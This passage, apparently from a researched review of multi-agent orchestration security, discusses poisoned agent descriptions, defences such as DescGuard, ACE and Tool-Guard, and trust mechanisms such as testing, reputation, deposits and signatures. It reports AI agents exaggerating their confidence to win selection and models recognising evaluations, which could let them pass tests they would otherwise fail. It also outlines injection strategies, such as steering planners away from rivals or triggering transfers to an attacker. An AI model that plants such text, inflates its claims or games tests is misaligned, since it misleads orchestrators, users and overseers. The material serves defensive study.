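The percentages fit a test of 51 scored questions, so the worst attack left 19 correct answers instead of 43. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The mildest attack left 38, a drop of five that could happen by chance in a single run. But four other runs, all with a defence in place, scored between 42 and 44, so the normal level looks stable, and the scores under all eight attacks fall below it. Some of the plan figures rest on very few cases. For example, the command-line agent appeared in one plan before the attack and about seven after it.

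The planner's instructions should have prevented several of these changes. Yu and colleagues print the prompt, which tells the planner not to split work that one agent can handle, not to dictate methods and not to add its own assumptions. Text from an outside provider led the planner to break all three rules. The prompt also describes a reviewer agent that accepts or rejects each plan, so the reviewer apparently accepted the bad plans.

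The experiment did not include the retrieval step that an orchestrator would use with a large registry. The database agent was already part of the system, and the planner read its description for every question. A registry's retriever would seldom shortlist a database agent for a question about language models, so the results apply only once the altered description is on the shortlist. Reaching the shortlist may not be hard, however. In the ToolHijacker experiment, relevant text alone was enough to get the tool shortlisted. The selector seldom chose the tool, but an attacker who only needs the planner to read the text does not need it to be chosen.

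An attacker whose agent never runs can't use it to steal data or earn money, so the most obvious motive is sabotage. Exclusion, the strategy that did the most damage, is also the one a commercial provider would have most reason to use, since steering the planner away from a rival can bring in business.

### Other planners and other descriptions

Yu and colleagues repeated three of the attacks (splitting too finely, excluding the web agent and demanding excessive work) with six planner models, including GPT-5, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. Each attack moved the plans in the intended direction on every model. Exclusion reduced use of the web agent to zero or nearly zero on all six. The effects of the other two attacks varied more, with GPT-5 showing the largest rise in the number of subtasks and Kimi-K2.5 the smallest. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the comparison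 measured changes in the plans but not how many questions the system then solved.

The same three attacks also reduced success on OWL, a separate multi-agent system with its own planner prompt. The attack meant to exclude the web agent reduced success from 68.6% to 46.0%. Use of the web agent fell from 63% to 24% of plans, a smaller drop than in the AutoGen system. The other two attacks reduced success to about 61 or 62%, a drop of only about four questions each.

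In a third test, the researchers replaced their hand-written descriptions with ones from public marketplaces. Excluding the web agent cut its use from 53% to 4% of plans, and splitting tasks too finely raised the average number of subtasks from 2.2 to 5.0. The researchers also had four models judge the original plans, and the judges agreed on the direction of the changes but not on their size. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size depends a lot on the system.

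### What a provider should put in a description

A program that calls a software function can rely on a fixed definition of its inputs and outputs, but a planner has only the provider's prose description of an agent. Yu and colleagues borrow from software interfaces to propose four things that a description should cover. They then use a language model to check 32,000 marketplace descriptions against them (20,000 from OpenAI's GPT Store, 8,000 from Coze and 4,000 from Baidu's Wenxin). The flight examples in the table are invented.

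| What the provider should state | Example for a flight agent | Descriptions without it, by marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Books one-way and return flights | 9 to 25% |
| Input | Route, dates and passenger names | 90 to 94% |
| Output | A booking reference and the total fare | At least 75% |
| Limits on use | Works only with airlines that sell online | 95 to 99% |

According to the paper's text, almost all descriptions state a function, but the figures in its table, weighted by sample size, show that about one in six does not.

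About 28% of descriptions overall, with a range of 23% to 36%, contain material that fits none of the four headings. This material includes both unlimited claims of ability and text aimed at a planner, and the survey doesn't separate them, so the figure isn't a count of attacks. Most of these providers were writing for people browsing a catalogue, who can try an agent without a formal list of its inputs. A2A cards have separate fields for accepted formats, so the gaps there may be smaller. The survey does support the narrower point that an attacker's additions would look ordinary, because so many descriptions already contain material outside the four headings.

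*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of MCP servers, found 3,093 cases where providers hadn't described what a tool returns and 1,285 where they hadn't described its parameters. In its experiment, complete information raised a tool's chance of selection by 5.9%. For security, however, Yu and colleagues care more about what a description contains beyond the four fields, because attackers add text there.

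### Rewriting descriptions at registration

Their defence, DescGuard, rewrites an outside provider's description before the planner sees it. It doesn't try to judge whether the provider is malicious.

1. A fixed program standardises the characters, removes invisible ones and strips out leftover web formatting.
2. A language model tones down emphasis, such as words in capitals and emphatic phrases.
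3. A language model sorts the content into the four fields. It discards anything about how the planner should plan or how other agents should behave.
4. A language model rewrites the rest so that it concerns only the agent being registered. It deletes unlimited claims, since narrowing them would mean guessing at the truth.

A separate model checks the output of each of the last three steps. If the output fails the check, the step runs again with the reason for the failure. If the output keeps failing, the description never reaches the planner. DescGuard never fills in a missing field.

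DescGuard handles the difficult phrase "supply a file path" fairly easily, by turning it into a statement about the agent's input. However, its rules would remove some honest text. In Yu and colleagues' own system, the reasoning agent's description contains advice that for complex inference "this agent should be invoked". Its author meant to help the planner, but DescGuard would remove the sentence because it has much the same form as the one on the emc2ai card.

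| Attack | Plan measure: attacked, then defended | Honest level | Questions solved: attacked, then defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split too finely | 6.30, then 2.19 subtasks | 2.00 | 68.6%, then 86.3% |
| Exclude the web agent | 3.8%, then 56.6% of plans use it | 60.4% | 37.3%, then 84.3% |
| Demand excessive work | 54.4%, then 47.8% of subtasks | 39.6% | 66.7%, then 82.4% |

Success returned to the normal level of about 84% in all three tests. DescGuard reversed less than half of the increase in excessive demands, but the system solved nearly as many questions as before. Yu and colleagues didn't test DescGuard against the other five strategies, including needless checking, the second most harmful.

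DescGuard had a small reported effect on honest listings. When the description was unaltered, the average number of subtasks went from 2.00 to 1.96, and success fell from 84.3% to 82.4%, which is a difference of one question. But this is a weak test of whether rewriting removes useful information, because DescGuard rewrote the database agent's description and GAIA questions seldom need a database. Even if the rewrite had left out something important about that agent, the results would hardly have changed. A better test would be to rewrite the web agent's description and see whether the planner still used that agent well.

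Yu and colleagues don't report how many tokens or how much time DescGuard uses. It needs at least six model calls for each description, three to rewrite it and three to check the results. The orchestrator makes these calls once per registration, so the overhead matters little for an agent that stays in the system for months. It matters more when an orchestrator draws new agents from a registry for every request, unless the registry does the rewriting and shares the result. DescGuard also has to run again each time a provider edits a description, or the provider could register harmless text and replace it with harmful text later.

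The rewriting models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. DescGuard puts random markers around the provider's text so that the provider can't easily fake the end of it, but Yu and colleagues don't guarantee that this works. If the code is public, an attacker can run their own copy and revise a description until the harmful part survives the rewriting. Yu and colleagues didn't test such an attacker.

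### Planning before reading any description

ACE avoids the problem because it writes its plan with placeholders and only then matches apps to them. In Yu and colleagues' notation, this becomes

(S, E, U) = a(x), then g is chosen using D

where a is the abstract planner. No description can change the subtasks, their order or their basic instructions. Disparaging a rival doesn't work either, because the matching model considers each app separately. By design, then, ACE should resist all eight strategies when the text concerns the general plan or other agents. Li and colleagues tested only the QuickRide attack, which is a form of exclusion.

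Descriptions still slightly influence the specifications. An app may need inputs in a different form from the placeholder's, so the matching model reads the app's description and writes code to convert them. ACE runs this code in a container with few permissions. *SPA* (2026), a later system that can also plan before it reads about the installed tools, treats the conversion code as untrusted and runs it in a restricted interpreter.

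ACE's planner works without reading the descriptions of installed apps, which can make tasks fail. One test request was to find the user's future flight. The planner planned for an app that searches for flights by origin, destination and date, but the installed app searched existing reservations, which was what the request needed. The matching model did not match the two, and the task failed. A planner that had read the app's description would probably have interpreted the request correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that users add more context to the request, which moves the work of planning back to the user.

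A large registry would make some of these failures rarer, because it holds more agents that might fit a placeholder, but it would also create another problem. Suppose one agent can arrange a whole trip, including flights, hotel and visa. A planner that doesn't know this will create three placeholders, and no single agent will match more than one of them. Descriptions help a planner decide how to divide the work, and ACE loses that help because it prevents the attacks by planning without descriptions.

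*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, a system that lets the planner read tool descriptions but checks each tool call before it runs. The checking model receives the request and the earlier approved steps, but not the descriptions. If a call looks wrong, Tool-Guard moves the tool being called to a separate list and has the planner choose again from each list separately. The tool remains available, but the planner no longer reads its description alongside the text that may have caused the bad call.

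Tool-Guard, a defence against poisoned tool descriptions, was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The poisoned descriptions were meant to trigger actions such as sending money to the attacker. With GPT-4o-mini as the planner and about 40% of the tools poisoned, the attack worked in 10.3% of cases without a defence and in none with Tool-Guard. Against an automated attacker that knew the defence, the attack worked in 15.5% of cases without Tool-Guard and 2.1% with it. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended system and took 3.7 times as long.

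Flagging calls that don't fit the user's request would probably work less well against Yu and colleagues' attacks. A payment to a stranger is easy to spot this way, but a second check of a fact looks like part of the task, as does sending the reasoning agent a question that should have gone to the web agent. When the planner leaves out a useful agent, there is no bad call to flag.

All of this concerns the first plan, which a planner may have to revise when a step fails. *Kaer* (2026) is a design for that stage that doesn't let the planner read what agents write. The planner instead receives one of a fixed set of failure messages. This is less restrictive than ACE, where no model reads an app's output at all. A malicious agent can still pick whichever message leads to the repair it wants.

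### A false claim in the right field

Suppose a provider lists an agent that can't book anything, but describes it as one that books flights, takes a route, dates and names, and returns a booking reference. The description is short, with everything in the right field and no boasts or advice to the planner.

DescGuard would let this false claim through because it compares the text with the four permitted fields, not with the agent's behaviour. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such claims may survive.

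ACE would probably also accept a false description written to fit the request, because the prompt instructs its matching model to match tools "if at all possible" and to reject only those with "completely different purposes". If several apps match and need the same permissions, ACE picks one at random, so it would choose a false flight agent over three honest ones a quarter of the time. If the provider published ten copies of the false agent, ACE would choose one of them 10 times out of 13, or 77% of the time. If a single copy declared fewer permissions than the honest agents, ACE could choose it every time.

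The two defences differ in how much of the plan a false description can affect. Neither team tested these cases, so the table gives the results expected from each design.

| Text in the flight agent's listing | DescGuard | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to handle each trip as a single step | Deletes it | Has already made the plan |
| Claim that a rival agent is unreliable | Deletes it | Considers the rival without seeing it |
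| Claim to handle any travel need | Deletes it | May accept the agent for more placeholders |
| False claim to book flights | Keeps it | Accepts the agent for the flight step |
| False claim to book flights, hotels and visas together | Keeps it, and the planner may merge three steps into one | May accept the agent for each step, but the steps stay separate |

With DescGuard, the planner still reads what remains of an agent's description before it divides the task, so a false statement of function can change the structure of the plan as well as which agent is assigned each step. A false limit on use could do the same. For example, if a provider falsely states that its agent accepts only one passenger at a time, the planner may split a family's booking into four separate bookings. With ACE, a false description can get an agent assigned to a step but can't change the structure of the plan.

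ACE also checks that each output has the right type, so an agent that is supposed to return a number but returns a paragraph causes an error. But an invented fare passes the check because it is a number.

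## False claims of ability and evidence that could replace them

Capability inflation is a false claim of ability in an otherwise clean, well-formed description. One example is the description of the flight agent that can't book flights. Such a claim isn't prompt injection, because it contains no instructions. It also differs from the empty praise behind framing bias, because "books one-way and return flights" is a factual statement that someone could test.

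The provider may believe the false claim. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) uses the term "confident-wrong" for an agent that returns a fluent, wrong answer with no sign of doubt, and treats such failures as honest mistakes about the agent's own ability. Language models judge their competence poorly, so a provider who lets an agent describe itself may publish an overestimate without meaning to deceive. A true claim can also become false if the provider moves the agent to a cheaper model without updating the description. The user gets the same bad booking in every case, but a dishonest provider will also try to get around any check the registry introduces.

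### Why reliable providers may stop trying

Mittal borrows an argument from the economist George Akerlof, who in 1970 analysed markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, the bad ones being "lemons". Buyers offer a price that suits the average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average falls. Applied to agents, the argument needs four premises:

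1. Some agents are reliable and others aren't, and only the provider knows which kind an agent is.
2. Any provider can publish any description for free, and nobody verifies it.
3. The more reliable orchestrators think an agent is, the more its provider earns in fees or extra work.
4. Providers maximise their income, and orchestrators draw rational conclusions from what they see.

Suppose one description did convince orchestrators that an agent was better than average. Providers of unreliable agents could copy it for free and would earn more by doing so, and it would soon mean nothing. A rational orchestrator ignores the claims and expects the same success rate from every agent:

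expected success = λ × r_H + (1 − λ) × r_L

Here λ is the share of agents that are reliable, r_H is their success rate and r_L is the success rate of the rest.

In a hypothetical registry, half the flight agents succeed in 92% of tasks and half in 55%, the rates Mittal uses in a simulation. Their descriptions are identical, so orchestrators expect a success rate of 73.5% from each. An orchestrator pays $10 times the success rate it expects, and the provider of a more reliable agent spends an extra $2 per task on a better model and more testing. These dollar figures are invented.

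| | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fee if orchestrators knew the success rate | $9.20 | $5.50 |
| Fee when they see only identical descriptions | $7.35 | $7.35 |
| Extra cost of reliability | $2.00 | $0 |
| Left over with identical descriptions | $5.35 | $7.35 |

The reliable provider can earn $2 more per task by switching to the cheap model, since its fee stays the same. If every provider switches, the success rate falls to 55% and the fee to $5.50. Each then earns less than the $7.20 a reliable provider would have kept if orchestrators could recognise quality.

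This result applies to providers who lower their quality and stay in the registry. Reliable providers would leave, as good sellers do in Akerlof's market, only if they could also earn more elsewhere. Suppose quality is fixed and a reliable provider could earn $8 per task by selling directly to customers who know its work. It would leave a registry that pays $7.35. But if 80% of the agents were reliable, the shared fee would be $8.46 and the provider would stay. With these numbers, reliable providers leave only when they make up less than about 68% of the registry.

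The decline in quality also depends on Mittal's assumptions that reliability benefits a provider only by changing what orchestrators believe, and that no single provider can change that belief. An airline that lists its own booking agent has a reputation to protect outside the registry, so it may keep the agent reliable anyway.

A test can restore the reward for quality if it is cheap for good agents to pass and expensive for bad ones to fake. Mittal writes c_H for the cost to a reliable provider, c for the additional cost to an unreliable one, and g for the gain from passing as reliable. The test separates the two kinds of provider when

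c_H ≤ g and c_H + c > g

In the example, g is $9.20 − $5.50 = $3.70 per task. A test that costs a good provider $1 per task is worth taking, but the test works only if faking a pass costs more than $3.70 per task.

Repeat dealing adds to the cost of faking, because an agent that orchestrators catch loses future business. Mittal estimates this loss as roughly

δ / (1 − δ) × p × g

where p is the chance of being caught in each period and δ is the value a provider places on next period's income relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, the expected loss exceeds the gain once p is above about 11%. If δ is 0.5, even certain detection only breaks even, so a provider who plans to disappear soon has little to fear. The estimate also assumes that a caught provider can't simply return under a new name.

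The results of Mittal's simulation match the theory. Without tests, the success rate falls to 55% within a few rounds. It stays near 92% with a test that costs 1.5 times as much to fake as an agent would gain by faking it. The simulation uses no language models and all its quantities are assumed, so it illustrates the argument but adds no evidence that real registries work this way.

### Orchestrators that believe the claims

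Unlike the rational orchestrators in this argument, real selectors often fail to discount every claim equally, as the experiments on praise showed. A selector that believes what it reads rewards the biggest exaggeration, which can be worse than choosing at random. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) tested this with ten simulated agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality accurately, and the other three added 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. A smaller test used three real agents built on Claude models, one of which claimed the highest quality but was deliberately limited to answers of one or two sentences.

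| How the router chose | Quality in the simulation (0 to 1) | Score in the Claude test (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest self-reported quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

The 0.95 for verified quality is more an assumption than a finding, because Prakash gave that router the agents' true quality. The figure shows the value of perfect information, which no real tester has. The Claude test had only ten tasks, and one of the competing models, Claude Sonnet, also judged the answers. Verified routing always chose Sonnet and still did no better than random choice, so the test provides little evidence about the benefit of verification.

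Prakash's abstract describes the paradox, in which choosing agents by their self-reports does worse than choosing at random, as reliable whenever dishonest agents are present. But this happened in only ten of 36 versions of the simulation, even though at least 10% of the agents were dishonest in every version. In most of those ten, at least 30% of the agents lied and the lies were large.

Small lies do less damage than large ones. To beat an honest agent that reports 0.95, an agent that adds 0.10 to its score needs a true quality above 0.85, so it is still a good choice. An agent that adds 0.40 can win with a true quality just above 0.55. Self-reported scores can therefore be useful when providers exaggerate a little, but they become dangerous when a few are willing to claim any score.

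### Honest overconfidence and strategic exaggeration

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated workplaces for finding failures between agents, includes a case where no agent was instructed to lie. An orchestrator had to choose one of three agents to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. Each agent rated its own ability. Only the legal agent could look up the company policies needed to spot the contract's most serious flaw, a clause on where customer data may be stored. The team ran the scenario 240 times with ten models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

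The orchestrator passed over the legal agent in 149 runs (62.1%), with rates ranging from 16.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.7% for Mistral Large 3. The legal agent found the serious flaw in 84.1% of its reviews, compared with 35.4% for a general analyst. However, only six runs ended with the risk missing from the summary and the contract approved.

Ma and colleagues also had each agent review the contract alone, then compared its score with its self-rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The commercial agent, which had no incentive to exaggerate, overrated itself the most, by 0.148 on average. The general analyst, which did have an incentive, had an average error of almost zero (−0.001). The self-ratings were coarse because agents could only choose low, medium or high. Still, the result is a reason to check for inflated claims even when a provider has no motive to make them.

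The deadline contributed far more to the misrouting than overconfidence did. The general analyst, whose self-ratings were accurate, received 57.1% of the contracts, while the overconfident commercial agent received about 5%. The orchestrator had 12 hours, but the legal agent's instructions pushed that agent to quote several days. When the team removed the time pressure from the orchestrator's instructions, misrouting fell from 77% to 20%. Claims of speed in a listing may therefore need as much checking as claims of skill.

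Competition can make agents exaggerate even when nobody tells them to. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six agents (four using small Qwen3 models and two using DeepSeek-V4-Pro) on 200 web-search questions. Each agent found a piece of evidence and stated its confidence that the evidence was relevant. The researchers then kept the evidence the same and asked again, but told the agents that the two most confident would be selected and rewarded. Stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral second request, and 95.8% of eligible agents raised theirs enough to cross the cutoff for selection.

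The standard remedy is a scoring rule that pays for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used the Brier score:

S = 1 − (r − y)²

Here r is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the evidence was relevant and 0 if not. When the score is an agent's only reward, the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. When the score was added to the reward for selection, the rise in confidence shrank to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

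The score fails to deter lying near the cutoff because overstating confidence by d lowers the expected score by only d², which is very little when d is small. Suppose an agent has an honest confidence of 0.60 but needs 0.70 to be selected, and selection is worth 0.10. Lying lowers its expected score by 0.01 but gains it 0.10. A larger penalty narrows the range of profitable lies but never eliminates it.

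Zhou and colleagues remove the incentive to overstate ability by subtracting the value of being selected from the agent's payment. In one test, agents could use a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each answer. With the plain accuracy score, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. Subtracting the value of selection cut this to 2.1%, and a second version that also charged agents for displacing better ones cut it to 0.8%. But both methods require the platform to know what selection is worth to the agent. When its estimate was off by 5%, the first version picked the right set of agents for only about 15% of questions, and the second for 46.5%. A registry might estimate an honest provider's profit on a flight booking, but it can't know how much a thief would gain from a passport number.

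These agents stated their confidence for each question, whereas a provider writes a description once, before any request arrives. The incentive is similar because a higher claim can win the work in both cases.

### How well descriptions predict performance

Wu and colleagues' AgentSearchBench gives the best measure of how much an orchestrator can learn from ordinary descriptions. They ran real agents 66,740 times on 2,952 concrete tasks and on the examples behind 259 broader goals, such as monitoring and comparing news sources. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. In a sample of 500 runs, its pass-or-fail grades matched those of human annotators about 97% of the time.

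Retrieval got worse as requests got vaguer. Of the best retriever's top five agents, 23.1% were suitable for broad goals and 37.5% for concrete tasks.

In a separate test, 11 rerankers, most of them language models, read the descriptions of 20 agents that had done comparatively well and ranked the agents. Wu and colleagues scored each ranking with NDCG@5, which gives 100 to a perfect top five and more credit for putting the best agents first. On concrete tasks, a random order scored 51.0 and the best reranker 64.6. Reading the descriptions therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap between chance and a perfect order on concrete tasks, and about a third on broad goals.

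The catalogue had no planted attacker, so ordinary vagueness, omissions and optimism were enough to produce this gap. Adding usage examples to the searchable text helped most retrievers, but providers write those examples too.

Wu and colleagues then gave the candidates short trial tasks. A language model wrote a test request for each goal, and the reranker used the candidates' graded answers along with their descriptions. Wu and colleagues write in the abstract that such trials "can substantially improve ranking quality", but the gains in the test on 100 broad goals were small.

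| Reranker | NDCG@5 from descriptions | With trial tasks | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.93 | 58.16 | +0.40% |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.82 | 61.71 | +1.46% |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 60.96 | 61.91 | +1.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.25 | 59.60 | −2.69% |

This may understate the value of trials against capability inflation. All the candidates were among the better performers for the goal, and Wu and colleagues found that a trial helps little when the agents give similar answers. An agent that can't book flights at all should be much easier to distinguish from one that can.

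### Trial tasks and outside testers

A single trial can't distinguish reliable agents from lucky ones. Suppose a registry sets ten independent tasks and accepts agents that fail at most two. With the success rates from the lemons example, about 96% of reliable agents and 10% of unreliable ones would pass. This filter is useful, and it works for newcomers because it requires no track record. But an orchestrator that tested 20 shortlisted agents this way would run 200 tasks before making one booking. Some trials also have side effects, since the surest way to test a flight-booking agent is to have it make a real booking.

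The calculation assumes that agents handle trials like any other work. But a dishonest provider can recognise the tester's account, or the style of its requests, and send those tasks to a better model. The unreliable agent would then pass as often as the reliable one.

A language model may also detect a test without help from its provider. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 showed much more awareness of being evaluated in traditional tests than in real traffic. In tests that simulated ordinary use, the rates were within 2.6 times those in real traffic. Trials should therefore look like customers' requests, come from changing accounts and continue after the agent is listed. This makes cheating harder but also makes the trials more expensive.

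Sharing test results would spread the work of testing. Mittal proposes that an agent's description include a measured success rate, along with the test used, the date, the number of samples, the model version and an expiry date. An independent tester would sign the result. This would provide evidence of the agent's ability, whereas a signature on an agent card only identifies the publisher.

The tester could be careless or corrupt, so Mittal wants attestations that others can check. The tester would publish a signed transcript of a public test that anyone could repeat. Orchestrators could also compare a tester's ratings with their own results and stop trusting one that is regularly too generous. If a tester picks tasks that favor a client, neither check catches it until enough customers have been disappointed. Making the test public also lets providers prepare for it, but keeping it secret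 would prevent outsiders from repeating it.

An attestation is effectively out of date once the provider changes the model. Mittal would cancel the old results at that point, but a dishonest provider has no reason to announce the change. Methods such as AgentProv, which checks what model an online service is running, might detect some of these unannounced changes.

Even a good attestation has to influence the orchestrator's choice. In one condition of the contract experiment, Ma and colleagues gave the orchestrator a registry of independently verified abilities, written as ordinary text. Misrouting fell from 77% to 53% across 30 runs. The orchestrator still chose the wrong reviewer more than half the time because the information competed with a deadline. For essential abilities, developers would do better to filter out unqualified agents in software before the model chooses.

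### Reputation and fake customers

Reputation systems judge agents on customers' real tasks, which avoids separate trials and makes it harder for an agent to behave well only when tested. But a provider can invent customers through a Sybil attack, in which one person operates many accounts that appear to be independent.

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents and recording their reputations on blockchains. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study of its live use that flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers on three blockchains as participants in coordinated Sybil campaigns. The study inferred this from patterns in the data, so some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that the main effect of removing suspicious reviews was to leave many agents without a score. Without one, an established honest agent looks the same as a newcomer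 or a fraud.

Payments are harder to fake than reviews, but counting them isn't enough, because a provider can pay itself and lose only the transaction fees. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) therefore rates a provider by tracing payments outward from providers the buyer already trusts. Fake accounts that pay only each other have no connection to that network. The paper uses 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a conventional system that recommends what similar buyers chose.

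*AgentValve* uses a related idea, limiting how much trust each participant can extend to another, so a thousand fake accounts can't pass on more trust than genuine participants have given them. Both designs disadvantage newcomers, who have no connection to the network until someone in it risks trusting them. An orchestrator could give new agents small, harmless tasks, such as looking up fares, and let them make bookings only once they have a track record.

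A good record can become a reason to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses a market in which agents with better reputations receive more valuable work. A good reputation is worth protecting, but it also gives the agent access to jobs where a single betrayal pays well. If the provider can then open a new account cheaply, losing the old reputation is a modest penalty.

### Deposits

A deposit gives a provider something to lose from its first task, even if it has no reputation. *Tempting the Agent* finds that financial penalties can change an agent's incentives where reputation alone is not enough. Mittal suggests deposits for both providers and testers.

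The lemons example can be used to estimate how large the penalty must be. Suppose that auditors check one task in ten and the provider forfeits a fixed penalty for each failure they find. An unreliable agent fails 45% of its tasks, so its expected loss per task is 0.45 × 0.1 × the penalty. This loss exceeds the $3.70 gain from passing as reliable only if the penalty is more than about $82. At that penalty, the reliable agent, which fails 8% of its tasks, would lose about 66 cents per task on average. Its $9.20 fee can cover that loss, but the provider has to lock up many times the price of a job, which favours large companies over solo developers.

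Someone must also decide whether the agent failed. An auditor can easily check whether a booking reference is real, but it is harder to judge whether a contract review was competent. Customers may make false complaints to collect the money.

Deposits work least well against data theft. Suppose an agent books the right flight at a fair price but also copies the traveller's passport number. An auditor who checks only the bookings would find nothing wrong. The agent would almost never lose its deposit, so a larger deposit would hardly deter it. The same agent would also pass trial tasks, receive an accurate attestation of its booking skill and collect good reviews from real customers.

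## Proving who is behind a listing

Test results, reviews and deposits help an orchestrator only if they belong to the agent it is about to use. A thief who successfully impersonates a well-reviewed airline benefits from the airline's record.

An orchestrator may need to check who published an agent's card, whether anyone has altered it since, whether the agent now running is the one described, and whether the card's claims are true. These checks need different kinds of evidence, and a single "verified" badge can obscure that.

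### What a signature establishes

To sign a card, the provider's software writes it in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. It then computes a signature from that text and a private key that only the provider should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a scheme in which changing one character after signing makes the check fail.

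A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text. To find out who that is, the orchestrator needs a certificate from a certificate authority, which vouches that the key belongs to a particular domain or organisation. Red Hat's scheme puts the certificates inside the signature, so the orchestrator can check the signature and the certificates against authorities it already trusts.

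The invented agent Tokyo Pocket offers only restaurant and sightseeing tips. Suppose its provider owns the domain tokyopocket.example and falsely claims, on a correctly signed card, that the agent books flights.

| What the orchestrator wants to know | Does a valid signature answer it? | The answer for Tokyo Pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the card? | Yes, if a trusted certificate links the key to a publisher | The owner of tokyopocket.example |
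| Has anyone altered it since? | Yes | No |
| Is the running agent the one described? | No | Unknown, since the owner may have replaced the program yesterday |
| Are the claims true? | No | No, the agent can't book flights |

The signature doesn't help the orchestrator avoid the bad booking, but it could help a cheated customer afterwards, because the provider can't easily deny having published the claim.

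Signatures on A2A cards are also optional. If an orchestrator accepts unsigned cards, an attacker who can alter a card in transit can also delete its signature. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) found a similar weakness in ACP, the IBM protocol that merged into A2A. Signature checks on ACP messages were optional, which led to serious integrity and confidentiality flaws.

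### Copied names, lookalike domains and forged records

An agent's name is free text, so anyone can publish a second agent called Skywren. The impostor signs the card with their own key, and the signature is valid. The orchestrator can detect the copy only by comparing the signer's domain with an expected domain, which it may not have if it is searching for any flight agent.

An impostor can also register a domain that looks right, such as skyvvren.example, with two v's in place of the w. Or they can replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks identical. Software that compares the domain with a stored copy of the real one will detect either change, but a person probably won't.

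*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft identity standard for agents (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a payment agent about to send $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker registers a domain resembling the supplier's and gets a valid certificate for it. The most common type of certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain, so the payment agent can't tell the impostor from the supplier.

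Mohan (2026), in *When AI Makes Everything Look Real, the Domain Still Tells the Truth*, argues that the domain remains a dependable signal even when a scammer copies everything else. Mohan's employer, Identity Digital, is in the domain business. The argument holds when an orchestrator already knows the right domain, but the orchestrator learns little from a stranger's domain.

An attacker can also forge discovery data, so that the orchestrator gets a false answer about where to find a card that may itself be genuine. The domain name system (DNS) translates domain names into network addresses, and a forged DNS answer can send the orchestrator to an attacker's server. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* describes a convention for listing agents in DNS. The convention relies on DNSSEC, which signs DNS records so that software can detect forged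 answers. DNSSEC doesn't stop lookalikes, though, because the owner of skyvvren.example can use it too.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposed directory that links each agent's name to a certificate. It works much as a domain name and certificate do for a website, as Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, explains. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, published the original design in May 2025. It has four stages:

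1. **Registration.** The provider submits the agent's details and a request for a certificate. A registration authority checks the provider's identity and the registry's rules, using software or human reviewers.
2. **Certificate.** If the checks succeed, the registration authority has a certificate authority issue a certificate that ties the agent's public key to its name. The registry stores the certificate with the listing.
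3. **Signed lookup.** An orchestrator sends the agent's name and the versions it will accept. The registry finds the newest match, checks the record's signature and certificate, and returns a signed address. The orchestrator then checks the registry's signature.
4. **Renewal and revocation.** The provider has to renew before the registration expires, and the registration authority checks the agent again. If someone steals the agent's key, the authority can revoke the certificate and remove or flag the listing.

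By default, orchestrators may reuse a lookup result for five minutes, so an orchestrator could keep using a revoked agent for that long unless it checks the certificate separately.

The lookup starts from a name, so it helps an orchestrator find a specific agent but not choose among flight agents. In the 2025 design, the name also includes an ability, such as "DocumentTranslation", so part of the name is a claim about what the agent can do. Huang and colleagues suggest that a governing body manage these names to stop people from registering other companies' names first.

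The design also leaves it to the orchestrator to confirm that an agent can do the task, for example by giving it sample tasks. Huang and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs as further evidence, with which an agent can prove things such as its access to a database without revealing the contents. But access to a flight database doesn't show that an agent books flights competently.

The April 2026 draft by Courtney and colleagues reduces an agent's name to a version number and a domain. The provider proves control of the domain by passing an automated challenge, then receives one certificate for the domain and another for that version of the agent. The registration authority records each registration, renewal and revocation in a transparency log, a public record structured so that any later edit can be detected. Separate search services can build indexes from these records.

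Under the draft, the registration authority checks only identity. The provider must supply a domain, a version number, at least one connection address and a certificate request. Submitting proof of legal identity or the card's contents is optional. If the provider submits the contents, the log stores a fingerprint that can reveal later changes. Otherwise, registration may not protect the contents at all, and the orchestrator has to rely on the card's own signature, if it has one.

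### What companies have deployed

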